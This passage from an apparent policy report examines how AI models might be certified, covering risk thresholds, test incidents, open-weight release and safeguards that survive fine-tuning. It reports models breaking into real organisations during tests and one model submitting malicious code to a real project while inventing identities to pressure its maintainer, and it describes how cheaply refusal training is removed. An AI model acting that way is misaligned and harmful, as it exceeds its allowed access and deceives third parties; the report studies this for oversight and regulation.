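Testers need about 23,000 inputs for a margin of one percentage point, and about 2.3 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion. Statistical certification could work well for a system with a narrow job where a failure rate of about 1% is tolerable. It is a poor way to decide whether a chatbot might help someone start an epidemic, especially because the method leaves out deliberate attacks.

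### Risk thresholds and their critics

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, for example a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. In 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended that developers define such thresholds. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions, so they suggested using the thresholds mainly to decide which capabilities should require stronger safeguards.

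The estimates are unreliable because errors in their inputs can compound. To find the risk that a model helps cause an epidemic, an analyst might multiply the chance that someone capable tries, the chance that they get past the safeguards, and the chance that the model's help makes the difference. If each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the highest possible answer is a million times the lowest.

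Some safety engineers would leave out the number altogether. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe respected practitioners who think that nobody can measure the probability of a design fault, and that demanding a figure wastes money and encourages self-delusion. On this view, a safety case should list the hazards, show what prevents each one and explain why the developer believes those measures work. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, gives this view some support because it requires careful work rather than a measured failure rate.

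But AI developers can't borrow much from the software standard. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain that engineers don't expect the final checks on critical software to find faults, and that finding any would cast serious doubt on how the developer had built it. Careful work is therefore a reason to believe that the software has no dangerous faults. Nobody believes this of large language models, because testers routinely find faults in them.

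Littlewood and Strigini favour using probabilities because people who argue that one set of practices is safer than another are making a claim about how often accidents will happen, even if they don't give a figure. They consider an analysis useful even if it concludes that nobody can be confident a system meets its target. The authority can then refuse approval, or accept a weaker target and admit that this is a political decision.

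For frontier models, a developer could give a range for each important risk and say how confident it is and which assumptions matter most. This seems better than either a precise-looking estimate or a safety case with no figures. Even a very wide range would help an approver, because it shows how much of the decision rests on judgement.

Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that less reliable software can be acceptable, because engineers correct faults once they appear in operation, which limits the total number of accidents. This argument could help the developer of a hosted model, who can correct every copy at once, as long as the first failure isn't a catastrophe.

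### When tests reached real systems

Testing itself became a hazard in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its system had broken into the hosting site Hugging Face. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) says OpenAI had reduced the system's safeguards because the system was meant to be in an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Meta and Google reported similar incidents in August and September.

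Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident involved one run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that checked only 10,000 runs would have had about an 80% chance of finding no incidents, even though its models were capable of attacking real companies.

UK AISI, which tests models for the government, also had trouble. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions during permissive cyber tests that involved real outside systems. In one test in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to break into a simulated network and turned to a real software project. It submitted malicious code and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed.

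Critics quoted by the Associated Press blame the companies' poor security, and better isolation would certainly have prevented some of these incidents, but the models' behavior matters too. When Anthropic replayed the July test from the same point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses for general release, so the figures don't show how the public version would behave.

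UK AISI also found that Mythos 5 often justified the attack by reasoning that its targets were simulated, when they were real. This suspicion seems to have made the model behave worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. An approver therefore can't assume that such suspicion always biases results in the developer's favour.

### Permits for experimental flight

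An aircraft manufacturer also has to test an aircraft before anyone knows it is safe, and the United States regulates those flights separately. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires an applicant for an experimental certificate to state the purpose of the experiment, how many flights or how much time it will take, and where the flights will happen. The FAA can also require any information it finds necessary to protect the public.

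Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft having experimental certificates*, an aircraft with an experimental certificate may not carry paying passengers. It must also stay in an assigned area until someone has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and has no hazardous features. Test flights must take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic, according to Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*. The FAA's *Order 8130.2D* (2000) set a minimum of 25 hours in the assigned area for some aircraft with an approved engine and propeller, and 40 hours for those without.

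No comparable permit exists for testing an AI agent that can hack. If a government required one, the developer would declare the purpose of the test, the safeguards it had switched off and the networks the agent could reach. An inspector would check that the agent could not reach anything else and that somebody could stop it quickly. The developer could then widen the agent's access in stages, as long as the agent behaved well.

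Perhaps both the test facility and the developer should hold the permit. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models reached outside companies. The Meta incident involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Inspecting that one facility could have protected the customers of all three developers.

Containment is harder for software than for aircraft. A prototype aircraft tested over the sea can fly only as far as its fuel allows, whereas an AI agent with one overlooked internet connection can reach a company on another continent in seconds. Strict isolation also makes a test less realistic and easier for the model to recognise as a test. Testers can reduce this problem by building detailed copies of real networks, but that takes time and money, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to use the real internet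 instead.

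## What changes once a model's weights are published

When tests before release miss a fault in an aircraft, aviation authorities can collect reports of defects, order repairs and, in the worst cases, ground the fleet. The developer of a closed model can similarly fix or withdraw it at a regulator's request, because every user depends on the developer's servers. Publishing the weights ends that dependence, so a decision to allow publication is much harder to reverse than the approval of an airliner.

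### The powers that survive

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards when someone finds a weakness, control who has access, or withdraw the model. A regulator that works through the developer loses these abilities too.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model |
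|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer can see requests and report misuse | Hosting companies can watch their own customers; nobody sees what happens on private machines |
| Correct | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a better version, but people may keep using the old one |
| Restrict | The developer can close accounts, check identities or remove features | The law can bind known businesses that host or use the model |
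| Recall | The developer switches the model off | Websites can remove the files, but existing copies remain |

Publishing the weights helps monitoring in one way. Anyone can examine them, so outsiders may find faults that the developer and its chosen testers missed. But outsiders can only warn people about these faults, because nobody can repair all the copies.

### Kimi K3

Anthropic could shut off Claude Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the US government's order in June 2026. No government could do that to Kimi K3 once its weights were published. The Beijing company Moonshot AI first offered K3 through its own service on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out a week later, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack simulated networks. (CAISI is the US government's centre for testing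 AI models.) Moonshot could still have strengthened the safeguards for every user before it published the weights four days later.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, small enough for a single hard drive. On the day the weights came out, he found seven providers selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Other companies, universities and individuals could download the weights too, and nobody has a complete list of those who did.

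Running K3 is much harder than storing it because it requires a server with several specialised chips. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. This gives governments some power over its use. China could order Moonshot to close its service and take down the files. The United States, if it had the legal authority, could make American websites remove their copies and forbid American cloud companies to run the model. Such orders would cut off many ordinary users, but would not reach copies on private servers or hosts in countries that declined to cooperate.

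The difficulty of running large models also protects people only for a while. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Open-weight models* page that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Moonshot AI also has no contractual right to recall *Kimi-K3* from anyone who keeps to its licence terms. The licence lets anyone copy, alter, sell and pass on the model. A business that sells access to it needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year, and the largest products must display the model's name.

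### How the safeguards are lost

The filters and monitoring on a developer's servers don't cover private copies of a model. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and a responsible hosting company may well use it, but an attacker will leave it out.

A published model keeps its refusal training, but further fine-tuning can undo it. Teaching a model to decline a request mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. UK AISI says this kind of training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

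Measured results support that description, at least for older models. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported removing the refusals from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two sets of test prompts and kept its general abilities. The next year Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research reported doing the same to a Llama 3 model of that size in half an hour on a single chip. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights, so removing its refusals would presumably cost more, but still very little compared with training the model. Safeguards built to resist removal might raise the cost.

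Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. K3 attempted the attacks without being modified, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused so few of UK AISI's cyber tasks that its refusals barely slowed the testers.

### Altered versions

People who download the weights can remove the model's refusals, train it on specialist data or connect it to new tools. Each change produces a version that the approving authority has never examined.

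Evidence about what a model can't do applies to altered versions better than evidence about what it refuses to do. If the original model couldn't help with a task even when testers tried hard to bring the ability out, a cheaply altered version probably can't help much either, though good specialist data or better tools may change that. Evidence that the original refused dangerous requests is almost no guide to a version with the refusals removed. An authority that approved a model because of its safeguards would therefore have no basis for approving the publication of its weights.

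### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Their answers range from about four to seven months.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | Four months on average | Relies on public benchmarks and leaves out unreleased models |
| UK AISI, 70 short cyber tasks, July 2026 | Four months for GLM-5.2, five for DeepSeek V4-Pro | Tests separate skills rather than a complete attack |
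| UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks, July 2026 | Just under seven months for GLM-5.2 | Uses few networks, none with active defenders |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability, October 2026 | Six to seven months for GLM-5.3 | Covers only cyber capability |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day of the period, it measured how far the best available open-weight model lagged by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This method is generous to open-weight models, because they can count as having caught up even with a lower score. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

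The true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. The forum post *how far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their strongest closed models unreleased, so Epoch's index can't include them.

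UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also warns that its figures can't be used to predict when such models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026.

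Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest closed models in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. It was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and never used one to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. However, K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and some real networks are also weakly defended.

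This lag limits what anyone gains by withholding a closed model. If open-weight developers keep up their pace, people will be able to download a similar model about six months later. UK AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Withholding a dangerous model from the public can therefore be worthwhile if the people who maintain important software get early access. Withholding it from them too would waste much of the time gained.

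Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag. According to Digital Trends, White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, and Moonshot had not publicly responded when it released the weights. If such distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, they will find it harder to imitate a model they can't query, though nobody seems to have measured how much harder.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

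In July 2026 reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It began with 25 signatories, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

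The signatories make a strong argument about competition. A start-up or university can build on an open-weight model without paying to train its own, and hosting companies compete to run it cheaply. UK AISI's results support this argument. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Customers can also keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work. No supplier can change their copy or take it away, a protection Fable's customers did not have. This permanence prevents a recall, but it is valuable to a hospital or bank that has built its systems around a model.

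The signatories add that outside researchers can examine open-weight models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). Some of the work of UK AISI's transparency team requires access to weights.

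The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

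The signatories concede that developers can't control published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a product that can be recalled, but by the time published weights have demonstrably caused harm, it may be too late to act.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website three days after the letter. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and about competition in at least some uses.

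He doubts their claims about safety. He thinks open weights may well make safeguards harder to develop, and that wide access may help attackers more than defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but not for weaker ones. He admits that the tests would have to be global to work, and would need China's agreement.

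Both sides have a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei says he isn't seeking protection from competition, but compulsory tests could still favour closed developers, because an open-weight model can't rely on safeguards outside the model to pass.

The evidence on cyberattacks is mixed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could respond by shipping fixes faster, though many organisations can't update that quickly. Amodei's case is stronger on biology, because a few months' warning is little help when defences take years to build.

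### Marginal risk

Supporters of openness often reply that information about hacking and viruses is already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this reply into a test of marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the model − risk if it does not

An analyst using the test first names a threat, then estimates how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. The test is fair to developers because it excludes dangers that would exist without their model. Anthropic used similar reasoning when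 it defended Fable by showing that other models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The comparison has to include cost and supervision as well as ability. A new open-weight model may have no abilities that closed models lack, but people can use it unobserved and often cheaply. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

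Small increases in ability also add up. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. If an authority allowed each release that added no more than six steps to what was already available, it would allow K3, then a model that reaches step 23, then one that reaches step 29. It would then have let everyone download a model that gets further than the strongest closed models in the test.

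A fixed limit on capability would prevent this, but once one developer had published a model above the limit, the authority would have to keep refusing others that added nothing to what was already available. A better approach would be to measure each new model against what was available on a set date, and to move that date forward only when defenders had caught up. The authority would then have to judge whether hospitals, banks and software companies were better protected, which is harder than running a benchmark.

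## How an open-weight model can be tested before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so before approving their release, an authority needs an estimate of how dangerous a capable adversary could make the model, including years later with better tools.

Developers have usually tested the finished model by sending it unsafe requests and reporting how often it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the refusal rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. UK AISI also thinks sending requests is not enough, because it doesn't let auditors assess changes to the weights. It favours giving auditors full access and measuring what the model can do after adversarial fine-tuning.

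Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also undo safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers may weaken them without noticing.

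In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests mostly suit closed models and do not account for risks distinctive to open weights. They reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. The evaluations of only one family met all four of their requirements, and most met none. A model whose evaluation falls short may still be harmless, especially if it is weak, but its developer's tests would not establish that.

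### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example of worst-case testing is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, a model with 117 billion weights that can run on a single specialised chip. OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests and published the weights in August. In the meantime, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

They covered biology and cyberattacks. They left out the third risk OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. They assumed an adversary that had technical experts, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

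The adversary's budget is fairly generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price at the time, the run would have cost about $4 million, so the adversary could have spent as much on altering the model as OpenAI spent on that run.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained it further in biology, with web access, and separately in hacking exercises. The table shows how the altered model did in biology. The expert scores come from different methods, so they can be compared only within each row.

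| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss | Against existing open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts | No clear difference |
| Little-known practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Significantly better |

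The first row is the best argument for this kind of testing. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer the questions, but the altered version beat the experts. An authority that tested only the released version would have recorded that the model had no ability to answer them.

OpenAI also compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that it had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of the four tests and worse on the other three. On tests run by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, the two models scored about the same.

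In hacking tests, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and neither model completed an attack on a simulated network unaided. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because of poor time management, misuse of tools and stopping too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Better software around the model might fix some of these problems without changing the weights, so its score could rise after release. The researchers tried several other ways of raising the score, and none added more than four percentage points, which is reassuring about the methods available in 2025 but is little evidence about those that may exist by 2028.

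OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High capability level in either field. The researchers also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

### What the reviewers questioned

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask whether it should release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine. Across all outside reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It rejected a proposal to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one, because it expected little further gain.

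METR was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's response to its six urgent recommendations, but not with the answer to the one that asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. This omission is serious because, according to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. The finding that gpt-oss was below High may therefore have depended heavily on a single test, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how close the altered model had come to High.

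Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for comparison with other models shifted, and OpenAI's account supports this. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss was generally better. Two Chinese companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with it. Because these competitors had published first, the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell, and OpenAI concluded that the model would not significantly advance the state of the art.

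OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models in its comparison, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more capable by comparison. But gpt-oss was significantly better at finding mistakes in unpublished protocols, the test that experts wrote from procedures they had used themselves. If practical laboratory problems stop most novices, that test should count for more than the others.

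OpenAI's study is still much better than the usual practice of counting how often a model refuses requests. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. But OpenAI's study had no published threshold and no reviewer who could have blocked the release, so it falls short as a template for an approval regime.

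### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If an attacker can always remove the safeguards with little effort, no model with dangerous abilities will pass a worst-case test. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of both.

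Many earlier methods gave a finished model extra training to resist tampering. The results looked promising partly because researchers chose their own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) instead applies a common set of tests, covering nine kinds of tampering, to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. The defences largely failed. An authority also could not guess a model's resistance from how its developer had trained it. Models with and without the developer's later training sometimes differed in resistance, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

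A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, using fairly harmless text about weapons-related biology. Software first flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total. Another used a small AI classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on subjects other than biology.

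The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material they had missed. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened the other defence in the comparison.

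In absolute terms, this is not much protection. The formula used earlier to estimate training compute also works for this attack:

Training: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

Attack: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The attack used about 1/1,800 of the computing that went into the model, or 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to do this could easily continue for longer. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the biology texts and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. But once one person has collected such data, anyone can copy it.

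Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information. A filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a long project in which the model has to combine many facts.

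The experiment also differed from real conditions. The models were small and performed well below the best models of their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. On the original question set, someone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

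OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources in the training data for gpt-oss. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering's success depends on the details of the filter, but developers seldom disclose them. An authority should therefore give no credit for filtering until it has tested the finished model.

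### Results from 2026 and the problems that remain

Several newer studies have tried to make filtering more precise. Harmless documents often contain a few dangerous passages, so removing whole documents wastes good data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They found this did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep, and that filtering suppressed the unwanted ones more strongly in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3, so nobody knows whether the trend holds for frontier models.

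Developers of biological models, which work with genes and proteins, already rely on filtering training data as a safeguard. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of the model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had measured how well filtering resists tampering in such models, or whether it works better in larger ones.

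Two other methods use the dangerous data instead of discarding it. One confines the knowledge to a small group of weights, which the developer deletes before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on models with at most 254 million weights, removing Spanish and the biology learned from Wikipedia. The method is a proof of concept and, like filtering, would probably fail if a user supplied the missing information. *DETER* (2026) tests the other method, which trains a model on the data in a way meant to make later fine-tuning on that subject harder.

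Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which affect an approver directly. Filtering training data seems to work better for removing whole fields of science than for preventing general tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests. It may not suit cybersecurity at all, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may not discover that its filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

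An authority would also struggle to keep up with altered versions after release. Casper and colleagues point out that testing a model under tampering requires a lot of computing, and that hosting sites already have trouble identifying and removing models that break their rules. The authority could probably test every major original release thoroughly, but not every version that people make from it.

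### Release in steps

If the tests leave doubts, a developer can offer restricted access first and publish the weights later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the update, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights.

A period of hosted access shows how people use a model with the developer's safeguards in place, but not what they would do with an altered version. Developers could learn more about that by letting selected outsiders fine-tune the model under supervision before releasing the weights.

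NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a view that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Moonshot left only about 11 days between launching Kimi K3 as a hosted model and publishing its weights.

Delaying release can also give defenders time to prepare, though a fixed number of months may be the wrong way to set the delay. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI reported show that a published fix can help attackers until users have installed it. A developer could therefore wait to publish the weights until enough machines have the fixes.

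In their longer report, Özcan and colleagues find no common standard for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights. In the most restricted tier they propose, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes, much as researchers get access to restricted medical databases.

This resembles a nuclear materials licence, which also approves the holder, but a leak of weights is harder to contain than a theft of plutonium. Suppose 100 institutions hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is:

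1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

One leak would make the model available to everyone, so an authority should put a model in this tier only if it could tolerate the model's publication within a year or two. Letting approved researchers work on the weights inside a few secure computing centres would be safer, though less convenient for them.

### A model that is dangerous after cheap modification

A model might refuse every dangerous request but become useful to a bioterrorist after $200 of fine-tuning. It would pass if the authority tested only the submitted version. But almost no capable model would pass if the authority required that nobody could ever make it dangerous, since enough data and computing can undo any safeguard. A workable rule needs to set a budget, between zero and unlimited, for testers' attempts to make the model dangerous.

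Let S(B) be the highest score that testers can reach on a test of dangerous ability after spending B dollars on altering the model. Let m be an allowance for better tools in future, and T the score at which the authority considers a model too dangerous to publish. The authority then approves publication only if:

S(B) + m < T

Suppose T is 50. The model scores 0 as submitted and 56 after $200 of fine-tuning, so the authority refuses to approve it, however small m is. The developer can still offer the model through its own servers, where users can't reach the weights, if its other safeguards are good enough. It can also train a new version on filtered data. Suppose the new version scores 21 after $200 of fine-tuning and 44 after $200,000 of fine-tuning and data collection. If B is $200,000, this version passes when m is 4 and fails when m is 10.

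The figures are invented, but they show where people would disagree. The authority should set B at what the best-funded group likely to share its work would spend, which could be millions of dollars. The amount a lone criminal could afford would be too low, because the criminal could use a model that someone else had paid to alter and then given away, and that person may not be malicious. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out one such case, in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights for others to use.

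No test can measure m, because it depends on tools that don't exist yet. The authority could test the original weights of older open-weight models with the latest tools and see how much their scores have risen since release. An allowance based on those increases would still be a guess, but it would be better than assuming that tools will stop improving on the day of approval.

T can also change. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders more rigorously, the same advice from a model would be less dangerous, and the authority could reasonably approve weights it had refused a year earlier.

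## Who can be made to seek approval

An authority can apply its budget for tampering and its limit on dangerous ability only if somebody submits the model. Boeing applies for type certificates because airlines can't fly uncertified airliners. An AI developer may be abroad, too small for the rule to cover, or not a single organisation.

### Four kinds of developer

Most AI rules, in force or proposed, use one or more of three triggers: training compute, the developer's size (usually measured by revenue), and what the model can do in tests. The table applies these triggers to four kinds of developer. The Chinese compute figure comes from ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) and the volunteers' figure from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The gpt-oss figure is an estimate based on the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI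 reported, assuming each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue above $500 million | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US developer of closed models | Above 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest models | Yes | Testers can measure it before release |
| US company that publishes weights | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, below the EU and Californian thresholds | Yes for OpenAI, no for most start-ups | Testers can measure it before release, if the law requires this |
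| Chinese company that publishes weights | Up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold but below California's | Varies, and foreign officials can't easily check | Foreign testers may get the weights only on publication |
| Volunteers training over the internet | Up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2025 | No | Nobody may be responsible for testing |

A capability trigger could in principle cover all four, but only if someone lets the authority examine the model.

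American developers of closed models are the easiest to compel, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. According to Lawfare, that was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. The order's legal basis is open to question, however. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the order was an unpublished letter and never appeared in the Federal Register. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that export rules cover transfers across borders, whereas Anthropic's weights stay in the United States and foreigners only use the service. A law that expressly required approval would avoid that objection.

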